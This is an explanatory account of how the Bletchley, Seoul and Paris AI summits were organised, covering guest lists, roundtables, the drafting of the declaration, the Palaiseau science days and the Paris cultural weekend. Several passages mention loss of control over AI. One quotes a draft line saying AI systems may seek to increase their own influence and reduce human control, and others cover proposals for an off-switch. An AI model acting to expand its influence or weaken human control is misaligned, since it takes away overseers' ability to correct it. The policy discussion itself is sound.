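# How the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 was organised, from the science days to the Grand Palais

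## The AI summits before Paris and the closed format of Bletchley Park

The AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025 with India as co-chair, was the third in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate near London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. South Korea and the United Kingdom held the second, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. India hosted the next summit in 2026.

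Each host could redesign the summit. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise Bletchley for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, gave evidence a week later to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). An MP asked him whether the coming summits in Korea and France would also be about safety. Clifford answered that this was for the hosts to decide, although the UK had pitched the job to them as an AI safety summit. Bletchley had brought together about 150 people, mostly in closed rooms. France instead built a six-day programme called AI Action Week around two days at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris, with a science conference, a cultural weekend for the public and a day for business.

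At these summits, a declaration is a text that the attending governments agree on and publish together. It is not binding. Clifford told the MPs that the Bletchley declaration was "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. Sherpas, the officials who negotiate the text for a head of state or government before the leaders arrive, do most of the work on it. A plenary is a session for all the delegates, who otherwise split into smaller tables and panels. A closed session admits only named participants, without press or public, and outsiders hear about it afterwards from its chair, if at all. A side event appears in the summit's listings, but another body runs it at another venue.

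### Who got into Bletchley Park

The UK government chose the guests. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set a limit of around 100 participants to ensure "a small and focused discussion". The summit was to deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and mainly with the dangers that somebody misuses such a model, for example in a biological or cyber attack, or that people lose control of it. The government thought that bias, misinformation and mass automation were better handled through existing international processes and national policy.

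Clifford and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at an Oxford school of government, were the two British sherpas. They began talking to governments and AI companies in early September, about two months before the event. Clifford explained the choice of guests in posts on X, which the British technology news site UKTN covered in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). He said the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tight focus. Many start-ups and investors had asked to come, but the corporate places would go to firms "building the most powerful models". Clifford denied that this was pulling up the drawbridge. On his account, the aim was to scrutinise the companies with potentially dangerous systems.

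The final list was longer and looser than that. The UK government published this list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the day before the opening. It has 27 governments besides the host, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and 7 multilateral organisations, 120 in all. It includes Sony, Salesforce and the trade association techUK, none of which was building the most powerful models. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* later put attendance at approximately 150 representatives, not much more than one each for the 120 outside bodies and the British hosts.

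Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reports, without naming anyone, that executives of medium-sized listed technology companies were frustrated at having no way to attend. Half of the industry representatives came from the United States, more than double the British share, according to a count in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

### Day one: a plenary and eight roundtables

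Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, opened the first day in plenary, and King Charles sent a video address. Representatives of several governments then spoke, along with the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British government team that tested advanced models and was about to become the AI Safety Institute. After that the delegates split into roundtables. The official programme, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists two sets of four, one on the risks and one on what various groups should do about them.

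| Set | Subject of the roundtable | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the risks | Misuse of frontier AI, including biological and cyber attacks | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian innovation minister |
| Understanding the risks | Unpredictable leaps in capability | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Understanding the risks | Loss of control over frontier AI | Josephine Teo, Singaporean communications minister |
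| Understanding the risks | Integration into society: elections, bias, crime, inequality | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute |
| Improving safety | What AI developers should do to scale up responsibly | Michelle Donelan, British technology secretary |
| Improving safety | What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| Improving safety | What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment |
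| Improving safety | What scientists should do | Angela McLean, British government chief scientific adviser |

The programme's term "break out" suggests that the four tables in a set ran at the same time. If they did, 150 people would make almost 40 to a table, and nobody could have attended more than two of the eight discussions.

Each roundtable began with a presentation of the taskforce's own experiments. Clifford told the MPs that in one of them, the model gave less ambitious career or life advice when the prompt contained cues that the user was working class. The experiments gave ministers, company executives and researchers concrete results to argue over, though Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, admitted to the same committee that much of this work had not yet been peer reviewed.

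Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch digital minister, gave the best account of such an argument when she spoke to reporters afterwards. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* review of the day, the companies presented their safety policies, and many of the researchers, campaigners and officials in the room replied that this was not good enough. Van Huffelen compared the companies to schoolchildren marking their own homework, and left believing that governments needed to regulate as fast as they could. She still thought it was a gain that all these people had debated intensely around one table, but she wanted trade unions, "ordinary people" and more of the Global South at the next one.

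At least one delegate found even this format too crowded for detail. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said in TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) that the summit covered too many topics to get far on open-source AI, the question of whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download and change. Her comment concerned only one topic, but it suggests that closed doors and a short guest list do not guarantee a deep discussion.

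The day ended with a panel on AI in education and closing remarks by Donelan. That evening the UK government published summaries of the eight roundtables, based on the chairs' reports, in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Each lists a handful of points, some of them surprisingly frank. Participants at Teo's table on loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule one out for future models. They thought that greater restrictions, or even a pause in some aspects of frontier development, might be suitable. Those at Zeng's table noted that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once it proves dangerous. The summaries do not attribute views to individual participants, so readers cannot tell whether a government, a company or a single academic suggested a pause, or how many people at the table objected.

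### Day two: the Prime Minister's group and the ministers

On 2 November the summit split into two tracks. Sunak convened a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan reconvened the ministers of all the attending countries. The National (2023) reported beforehand that Sunak's track would have two sessions. The first would bring together a small number of governments and international bodies, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video, to discuss priorities for the next five years. In the second, the heads of the main AI companies and some academics and campaigners would join them to discuss testing models before release.

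Clifford told the MPs that day two had its own invitation list, which included nine AI developers: the seven that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, the French start-up Mistral, as a voice for open-source models, and Elon Musk's company xAI. Governments had to be "like-minded" to be invited, which excluded China, although it had taken part fully on the first day.

This caused some confusion for a day or so. China was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and Britain declined to explain why. The Chinese science ministry then announced that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday, The Japan Times (2023) reported. The two accounts are consistent because the meetings ran on separate tracks, and Wu attended Donelan's meeting but not Sunak's. Clifford confirmed this in Parliament the following week.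 He denied that there had been any quarrel and said the reason was jurisdiction. Chinese AI companies do not serve Western customers, he said, Western companies do not serve Chinese ones, and the testing under discussion was intrusive enough to need a history of security co-operation between the governments involved.

The hosts also published summaries of three roundtables that British ministers chaired on the second day, 2 November. These summaries, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), are much blander than those of the day before. One mostly lists beneficial uses of AI, from tackling fraud to translating languages. The most specific covers Donelan's session on next steps, where some ministers worried about deepfakes in the many elections due in 2024.

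### Three documents and where they came from

Bletchley is best known for its declaration. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to co-operate on understanding the risks. China, the United States and India were all among them. (Chile is on the declaration without having been on the guest list of the day before. New Zealand was on the guest list but joined the declaration only in October 2024.)

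This text was written in the weeks before the delegates met at Bletchley Park. The UK government announced it on 1 November in a press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), which referred to that day's roundtables in the future tense. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a draft of 16 October that attendees already had, and a second document setting out officials' aim to settle the wording by 25 October.

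Their quotations from the draft show roughly what the negotiators changed. On the problem of control, the draft said that "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The published declaration has "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is much vaguer about what might go wrong. The models' "most dangerous capabilities" became their "most significant capabilities", but the phrase about catastrophic harm survived almost intact. So officials negotiated over the substance of the text in the second half of October, before any of the roundtables had met.

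The public part of the preparations had little effect on the declaration either. Four institutions held official workshops before the summit: the Alan Turing Institute on 11 October, the British Academy on 12 October, techUK on 17 October and the Royal Society on 25 October. The government promised to feed the results into its planning for the summit. That may have worked for the sessions, but the timing was poor for the declaration, since two of the four workshops took place after the draft was in circulation, and the last was on the day by which officials hoped to be finished.

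The second document, the statement on safety testing, came from Sunak's small group on day two. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments behind it were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford's nine developers appear as ten names because Google and Google DeepMind are listed separately.

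The participants agreed that models should be tested for dangers to national security, safety and society, both before and after release, and that governments had a role in ensuring that outsiders did such testing. The declaration includes testing only as one item in a general appeal to developers, so the smaller group went further than the 28 countries, though how much further is open to dispute. Clifford conceded to the MPs that any party could in theory walk away the next day. Three of the companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had already promised the UK early access to their models in June, and Sunak did not explain to TIME what the new agreement added for them. In the UK government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Germany said only that it was "interestedly taking notice" of Britain's new testing institute.

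Ministers agreed in their track to support a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which later became the International AI Safety Report. China signed up to this agreement. The idea for the report also predated the meeting, as the papers circulated with the October draft included a British proposal for an annual report by an international panel of academics.

The results of the conversations themselves are harder to find, but the chair's summary of the whole summit includes some of them. The hosts listed more ambitious proposals that participants had raised but put off. Governments might presume a model dangerous until somebody has shown it to be safe, and might test models during training as well as afterwards. AI in critical infrastructure might need an infallible off-switch. The hosts attributed none of these proposals to anyone and referred them to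 the next summits, in Korea and France.

### What the press and civil society could see

Journalists worked from a media centre in a separate building. According to UKTN, which had a reporter there, their only chances to ask about the talks were a few short interviews and some off-the-record briefings. Anyone who left the media room without permission and a government chaperone risked being challenged by security or the police. One prominent journalist compared the arrangements to those of an event run by the Chinese state.

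On 1 November the public could watch a livestream of the keynote speeches and, at the end of the day, another in which the roundtable chairs briefly summarised their sessions. Clifford and Donelan had each held an online question-and-answer session in October. On the first day, a small group from Pause AI, which wants a halt to the training of more powerful models, protested with placards outside the gate.

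Civil society groups attended in modest numbers. Axios called Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, one of three civil society representatives "at the summit table". The guest list included 46 academic and civil society bodies, so Axios was probably referring only to Sunak's session on day two, since Kak was commenting on the testing agreement. Kak welcomed the agreement but also told TIME that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society people present were American or British, and said the decisions that mattered were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room".

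Marda's remark points to a second restriction at Bletchley. The roundtables were closed to the press and most of the world, and an invitation to the summit did not give access to the places where governments settled the texts.

Clifford, the former organiser, kept to the confidentiality rule afterwards. When the committee's chair asked him where agreement had been hardest, he declined to discuss the negotiations or what anyone had said in closed session. He instead named three themes: open-source models, how broadly to understand "safety", and the gap between the few countries that develop frontier AI and the many that only use it.

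### What Seoul kept and what it changed

At Bletchley the British had announced the Korean meeting as a "mini virtual summit", but only the leaders' session was held online. It took place on 21 May 2024, with South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak as co-chairs, and lasted 102 minutes, according to the times given in *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Ten governments (counting the EU), the United Nations and the OECD took part. Divided equally, the time would have given them eight and a half minutes each, with none left for the AI companies in the session. Japan's prime minister contributed a video message, and Australia took part in the outcome document only. The ministers met in person in Seoul on 22 May.

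The Seoul summit kept Bletchley's two circles of governments. The eleven governments listed as backing the leaders' Seoul Declaration in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) are the same eleven that backed the safety-testing statement. The wider circle met at ministerial level, and 27 countries and the EU supported its statement, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. China was again invited only to the ministers' meeting, and this time it is not among the supporters of the ministers' statement.

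Two changes at Seoul look, in hindsight, like steps towards Paris. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to safety as themes, and the Korean foreign ministry ran an all-day AI Global Forum alongside the ministers' meeting, at the same location and with mostly the same people. In *The AI Seoul Summit*, the Washington think tank CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the extra themes diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. It also credited Seoul with a substantive result, an agreement by ten countries and the EU that their AI safety institutes would work together. The safety promises that companies made in Seoul fell due in Paris. French officials were already telling CSIS that safety would be one of five topics at their own summit.

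### The Paris week

France kept a leaders' meeting at the centre and held far more events around it than Korea had. Britain had held four official workshops before its summit, whereas the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports some 100 preparatory events around the world and more than 100 others on the margins of the summit. Different parts of the week had different organisers and audiences. The ministry's calendar lists open entry only for the cultural weekend. For most of the other segments, it gives the kinds of people who would attend but not whether they had to register or needed an invitation. The leaders' plenary was for heads of state and government and their invited guests.

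| Date (February 2025) | Segment | Venue | Organiser | Terms of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | Science conference | Institut Polytechnique de Paris, Palaiseau | Institut Polytechnique de Paris | No open entry in the ministry's calendar |
| 8 and 9 | Cultural weekend | Various places in Paris | French Ministry of Culture | Open to the public |
| 10 | Forum, the first day of the summit proper | Grand Palais | French government, with India as co-chair | No open entry in the calendar; for governments, businesses, researchers, civil society, artists and journalists |
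| 11 | Leaders' plenary, the second day of the summit proper | Grand Palais | French government, with India as co-chair | By invitation |
| 11 | Business Day | Station F, a start-up campus | French government | No open entry in the calendar; for companies, financial institutions and investors |
| 11 | Side events | École Normale Supérieure, Ministry for the Ecological Transition and others | The host of each event | Up to each host |

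## The science days at Palaiseau, 6 and 7 February

AI Action Week opened with an academic conference, "AI, Science and Society", on the campus of the École Polytechnique in Palaiseau, south-west of Paris. The Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris), a group of six engineering schools that includes the Polytechnique, organised it. Getting in was easier than the foreign ministry's calendar suggested. On 8 January the group's president, Thierry Coulhon, issued an invitation with a link to an online registration form. ENSAE Paris, one of the six schools, posted it on its public website as *Inscrivez-vous pour participer à la conférence "AI, SCIENCE AND SOCIETY"* (2025). Coulhon urged readers to register soon and set no other condition.

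More than 3,800 people took part, according to IP Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025). They included students, teachers and entrepreneurs as well as researchers. The total was about 25 times the attendance at Bletchley Park.

Academics ran the programme. Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and the French institute Inria, was general chair, and Eric Moulines of the École Polytechnique was local chair. IP Paris' *AI, Science and Society* lists ten members of the scientific committee, including both chairs. All ten held posts at French institutions, and none was a diplomat or a member of the summit team.

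The conference alternated between plenaries, which everyone could attend, and symposia, half-day sessions on one subject that ran in parallel. The advance programme from IP Paris had this order:

| | Thursday 6 February | Friday 7 February |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Inauguration; plenaries by Eric Xing, Emmanuel Candès and Asuman Özdağlar; roundtable on where foundation models lead | Symposia on sustainability, the mathematics of machine learning, health, and education |
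| Afternoon | Symposia on generative AI, foundation models, large language models, and trustworthy AI | Plenaries by Michael Jordan, Yoshua Bengio, Danielle Allen, Erik Brynjolfsson and Philippe Aghion |
| Evening | Plenaries by Bernhard Schölkopf and Yann LeCun; a conversation between them, Jordan and Stéphane Mallat | Roundtable on living in a world built on AI; closing speech |

Afterwards the organisers counted 94 speakers, 12 plenary sessions, 9 keynotes, 7 symposia and 9 roundtables. (The programme has eight symposia, so either one fell through or the organisers counted differently.)

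Much of this was ordinary science, which a head of government could do little with except fund more of it. REDEEM's *Join us at AI Action Summit 6-7/02/2025 at Ecole Polytechnique* (2025) announced that Batiste Le Bars of Inria would present a result on training a model across many machines without a central server at the poster session. Candès presented a mathematical reasoning model that needed a thousandth of the usual training data. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind went over the history of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures.

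A few sessions were closer to policy. The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the UK AI Safety Institute planned a Friday morning panel on risk thresholds, the points at which a frontier model becomes dangerous enough to need extra precautions. At midday the OECD planned to launch a survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries on software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025).

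### What the speakers argued

Jordan had built the conference around the idea that intelligence is social. The conference's concept text, which appears in GWU Competition Lab's *AI, Science and Society*, objects to describing AI as merely "human-like", because intelligence also arises from the interactions of people, communities and institutions. He therefore argued that regulators of sociotechnical systems, which combine people and technology, should act on the equilibria these systems reach rather than on the underlying algorithms.

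In economics, an equilibrium is a state in which no party would gain by changing its behaviour if the others kept theirs the same. Jordan's talk dealt with privacy, where a company offers a service that runs on personal data, users decide how much privacy to give up for it, and the company adjusts its offer to what they accept. In Jordan's view, a regulator should care about the equilibrium this process reaches and whether people get a fair return for the privacy they give up. Inspecting the code would not show this. The approach does not fit easily with the Bletchley agreement on testing individual models.

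Jordan wanted a new discipline that combined computer science, statistics and economics. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York who was in the audience, admired the talk. But in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, McDermid (2025) argued that incidents with AI involve more complicated trade-offs than a game between two parties, and that the discipline should also include safety engineering, sociology and ethics.

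LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spent much of his talk comparing large language models unfavourably with babies. He said a four-year-old has already taken in more data than a language model's training set contains, most of it through the senses, and has learned from it how the physical world behaves. He wanted AI that builds such a representation of the world and can use it to reason and plan. According to slides by Alistair Knott, a computer scientist from Wellington who toured the week's events, LeCun also called AI regulation "medieval" and said Europe "has nothing to offer" cutting-edge research (Knott, in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*).

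The press was most interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would surpass humans in all areas. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that it was close. Jordan, the general chair, called such claims "hype and hysteria", according to Dawn's *Scientists’ conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025), though he also said that AGI would happen some day. IP Paris's summary reported a "consensus" that AGI did not yet exist and might never come about in its classical definition. Agreement that AGI did not yet exist is plausible for February 2025, but agreement that it might never come about is hard to reconcile with Jordan's statement, and harder still with the views of Bengio, who was on the same programme and feared that humanity could disappear within ten years. The organisers seem to have played down the disagreement that mattered most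 for the leaders' agenda.

Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, said that "we must go beyond mere AI safety" and ask how to design systems that serve citizens and strengthen democracy. She opposed leaving AI to technical experts or to the market. Schölkopf, of the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, likewise said that engineers and companies should not be solely in charge of it.

Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, thought that AI was already speeding up coding and research but that any wider growth would depend on education and public investment. Aghion, an economist at the Collège de France, was more optimistic because he expected AI to speed up the search for new ideas, such as those for new materials. IP Paris reported that most of the scientists favoured open-source models as a check on the power of a few large companies, but gave no count.

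### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report in his plenary. Ministers had agreed at Bletchley to support this study of the science, and Britain, as host of that summit, commissioned him to lead it and placed the secretariat in its AI Safety Institute. About 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel had one representative each from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. An interim version came out in May 2024, for the Seoul summit, and the full report came out on 29 January 2025, eight days before the science days began.

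The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* was modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give governments a common account of the evidence. In it, experts examined what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and what techniques exist to reduce them. They made no policy recommendations, and the British government stated that neither governments nor industry had influenced the content.

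The report divides the risks into three groups: malicious use, such as cyber attacks or help with biological weapons; malfunctions, from biased decisions to loss of control; and systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market or dependence on a few companies. Some experts thought loss of control was implausible, others thought it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. In its press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the UK government highlighted the progress of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out complex tasks on their own. It also listed what researchers still needed to find out, including how quickly capabilities would advance and how the models work internally.

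Bengio presented the findings at least twice that week, first on Thursday at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris. There he went well beyond the report, offering his own conclusions, which the 30 governments behind the panel had not asked for. He told the audience that the arrival of DeepSeek, a cheap and capable Chinese model, had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", according to the Kenyan paper The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). He called for heavier international regulation and far more money for safety research, saying, "Without government intervention, I don't know how we're going to get through this."

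On Friday at Palaiseau, Bengio kept closer to the text of the report. McDermid, who had contributed to it, recalled that Bengio's biggest concern was the pace of change, which had been significant even since the writing finished in late 2024. A roundtable followed, with speakers including Nuria Oliver of ELLIS (2025), a European network of AI researchers. The speakers worried about cyber security and the concentration of power in a few organisations. They broadly agreed that reducing the risks would take policy as well as engineering, and that effective regulation can help innovation. This discussion makes Knott's impression that the conference featured more people "from the anti-regulation camp" look one-sided. His impression fits LeCun well enough, but not Bengio's roundtable, Allen or the panel on thresholds.

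### The safety conference at the OECD

Many of the people most worried about AI were at a different conference on those two days. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit founded in 2024 with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as president, held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters at La Muette, in the west of Paris. The OECD advertised it as free and livestreamed. It had more than 40 talks, and the speakers included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Maria Ressa and Joseph Stiglitz, the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. Bengio also spoke there, on the scientific benefits of AI and the risks of autonomous agents, according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part.

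Hinton spoke by video link. He argued that language models understand in much the way people do, adjusting the meaning of each word to its context and reconstructing what they know instead of looking it up. Unlike people, he said, copies of a model can share what they have learned almost instantly. He called the implication that AI would overtake people a "very scary conclusion", as reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*.

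Other speakers were less interested in superhuman machines. Stiglitz thought the main problem was companies whose interests do not match society's, while Ressa thought it was an online information system that rewards lying. By Knott's account, the physicist Max Tegmark tried to separate useful AI from dangerous AI. He said medicine and most other benefits need only "tool AI", so governments could prohibit AGI without losing them. He cited drug regulation as evidence that an industry can function when it has to prove safety first. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, conceded that nobody yet knew which limits to set, but argued that governments should build the capacity to respond now.

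Unlike the conference at Palaiseau, this one ended with a joint text, the association's ten-point call to action. In it, the association asked lawmakers, academics and the public for binding safety standards, international co-operation and more publicly funded research, among other things. Russell linked the call to the summits in his closing words, saying that the series gave him hope but that "we must turn hope into action, soon".

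The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that itself wanted more regulation, noted in *IASEAI '25* (2025) that most of those present already agreed on the need for safety, which was the event's weakness. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, was more impressed, and in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) she praised the association's conference and a related event for their serious work on present-day harms. Both assessments can be right, but the format gave neither side of the regulation debate much reason to answer the other. LeCun was telling one audience in Palaiseau that regulation was medieval while another in La Muette heard that its absence might be fatal. Bengio and Knott were among those who heard both.

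### From the lecture halls to the leaders

On the opening morning, Coulhon told the scientists that they had a responsibility to equip world leaders with their insights and questions, but the conference had no obvious way for them to do so.

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, opened the conference with Coulhon and Laura Chaubard, the president of the École Polytechnique. IP Paris lists three French ministers who attended at some point: Clara Chappaz (AI and digital affairs), Philippe Baptiste (higher education and research) and Thani Mohamed Soilihi (the French-speaking world and international partnerships). Several ministries and embassies took part, as did the UN and the OECD, but the organisers named no foreign minister or sherpa. Chappaz had to divide her time, because the OECD expected her at La Muette late on Friday morning to launch a system under which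 AI companies report how they follow a G7 code of conduct.

There is no sign of a formal report from the science days to the leaders. IP Paris published its own account on 10 February, when the forum was already under way at the Grand Palais. The account consists of short summaries, quotations and links to the recordings, and describes the conference as having "laid the groundwork" for the discussions to come. It does not mention any recommendations or handover to the summit.

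A report would have come too late to influence the summit statement in any case. On 7 February, the day of Bengio's plenary, officials in Brussels sent EU delegations the text "to be adopted" in Paris. This was already a revised version, and the cover note in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) mentions only a minor update to the title. Some of Bletchley's preparatory workshops had also come too late.

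The Paris declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, does not mention the International AI Safety Report. Timing does not explain the omission, because governments had had the full text since 29 January and the interim version for eight months before that. Chappaz had also said in the British press release that the report's insights would inform "crucial discussions" at the summit. The declaration commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and looks forward to a separate scientific panel under the UN.

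Knott wrote in a second set of slides, *A summary of what’s in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, that the report was meant to inform the discussion in Paris, but "that didn't happen". This slightly overstates the case, because Bengio did speak at the forum on 10 February, in a session with Amodei on safe and trustworthy AI, according to OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*. But Knott is right about the declaration, and the more likely cause is political. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, described the whole summit as a turn away from risk and towards opportunity and national self-interest. Negotiators who wanted that turn had little reason to cite a catalogue of dangers, however early it reached them. The report also contained no recommendations for them to adopt.

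The most direct contact between researchers and a head of state came before the conference, on the evening of Wednesday 5 February, when Macron had dinner with LeCun and 20 other prominent researchers. The Élysée gave these details to AFP, whose story ran in the Hong Kong paper The Standard. ELLIS named two of the other guests, Schölkopf and Francis Bach of Inria, who both also spoke at Palaiseau. Neither account covers what they discussed. If Macron heard any scientific argument that week and could question it, it was probably at this dinner, which was smaller and more private than any roundtable at Bletchley.

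In the roundtables at Bletchley, scientists could challenge company executives directly, in front of the ministers who might regulate those companies, though the scientists did not take part in drafting the declaration. At Palaiseau they could speak on the record to a far larger audience, but most of the ministers who might have had to answer them were not yet in Paris. Anyone can still watch the recordings.

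## The cultural weekend, 8 and 9 February

AI Action Week moved from the campus at Palaiseau into Paris on Saturday 8 February, and its audience changed from researchers to the general public. The Ministry of Culture ran the weekend, with support from the foreign ministry. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, gave the summit a societal and cultural objective, an economic one and a diplomatic one. The weekend mostly served the first, according to Maddyness, a French news site about start-ups. It was the only part of the week that France designed for people who might know nothing about AI.

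Entry was free at both venues. The national library, the Bibliothèque nationale de France (BnF), required a reservation for its talks and workshops on Saturday 8 February. Visitors didn't need one for the exhibition at the Conciergerie, a medieval palace that later became a prison, which ran on both days. These terms come from Le Bonbon's city-guide listing, *AI in the Service of Art* (2025). Graziella (2025), in *A free cultural weekend on artificial intelligence at BnF and La Conciergerie*, told readers to register for "the events" without saying at which venue. Le Bonbon linked to tickets for 8 February only, so registration was probably required only at the BnF.

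The French Ministry of Culture later reported more than 14,000 visitors. The figure appears in a passage about the Conciergerie, so it probably excludes the BnF, for which the ministry's account has no figure. Even so, it is well over three times the attendance of the science days, though the two are hard to compare because someone could visit the video installations for half an hour, while the science days offered two days of lectures.

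### At the library and the Conciergerie

The BnF was open for the event from 9.30 am to 9 pm. *Le Week-end culturel de l'IA à la BnF*, the French Ministry of Culture's programme, lists six round tables during the day, on artists' rights, heritage, news, genealogy, museums and a television series about AI. There were also workshops and stands. Children aged six to ten made a card game about Greek heroes with some help from generative AI. Visitors could speak into an old telephone and watch their words turn into a picture, or chat with imitations of King Francis I and the novelist Marguerite Duras. The association Cartooning for Peace showed press cartoons about AI from around the world, and the radio station RFI recorded programmes in front of the public.

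The evening was devoted to film. It began with prize-winning shorts from a festival that accepted only works made with generative AI at every stage, followed by a seventh round table and a discussion with the audience.

At the Conciergerie, the curator Franck Bauchard assembled about twenty works under the title "Machina Sapiens". According to the French Ministry of Culture's *Le Week-end culturel de l'IA à la Conciergerie*, the first of its three parts covered everyday interfaces such as facial recognition, the second the people, machines and data behind AI, and the third science fiction and speculation. On Sunday afternoon, three artists, including the composer Jean-Michel Jarre, gave masterclasses.

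Some of the work was quite critical of the technology. Stéphane Degoutin and Gwenola Wagon showed videos that pushed the biases of AI-generated images to an extreme, and a video by Iyo Bissek dealt with colonial domination. A 94-year-old visitor named Pierre told the French Ministry of Culture that the exhibition was admirable but a little incomprehensible at his age, and wondered how much energy it took to make such images. The ministry published his comments on its website, but the weekend gave him no way to put his question about energy to the summit.

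### Dati's initiative

Rachida Dati, the culture minister, treated the weekend as her own project. Gauvin reported in *A big cultural weekend dedicated to AI* that when Dati opened it at the BnF, she said it was her initiative, that President Macron had agreed to it and that the government had not originally planned it. In the text published by the French Ministry of Culture, she said only that she had wanted to hold the weekend "with the President of the Republic". But the text carries the usual French warning that only the words as delivered count, so she may well have added the rest when she spoke.

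Two months before the remark, *Culture relegated at the IA summit* (Szczepanski, 2024) described strong tensions between the Élysée (the president's office) and Dati's ministry. Macron had promised culture a leading role at the summit, and the ministry and the creative sector felt that he was not keeping his promise. The Élysée replied that the opportunities and risks of AI for culture would be at the heart of the event. It is unclear when Dati and Macron settled on the weekend, but the quarrel makes her version plausible. It also suggests that the weekend was partly meant to give culture the place she thought it lacked at the Grand Palais.

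In the French Ministry of Culture's announcement, Dati said she aimed to show a wide public the opportunities AI offers creators, without avoiding the challenges and risks. The ministry also promised a platform where researchers, creators and the public could "reflect together". Dati's speech kept roughly to this balance between opportunities and risks. She compared AI to the invention of paint in tubes, which let the Impressionists work outdoors, then spent most of her time on what artists and journalists could lose. She wanted to avoid both excessive pessimism and naive enthusiasm.

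The weekend was also formally connected to the summit through "Innovation and Culture", one of five preparatory tracks, each under a special envoy. Roxanne Varza led this track. Its aims, according to the Élysée's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, included spreading AI faster, respecting copyright and supporting reliable news. The track drew on the needs and views of more than 150 organisations in 20 countries.

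The ministry said its two tasks for the summit were to co-ordinate the cultural contributions with Varza and to organise the weekend. Organisations could therefore feed their views into the track, while the weekend was for the public. The ministry did not explain how anything from the weekend would be passed on to the cultural contributions.

### The debate on AI and the news

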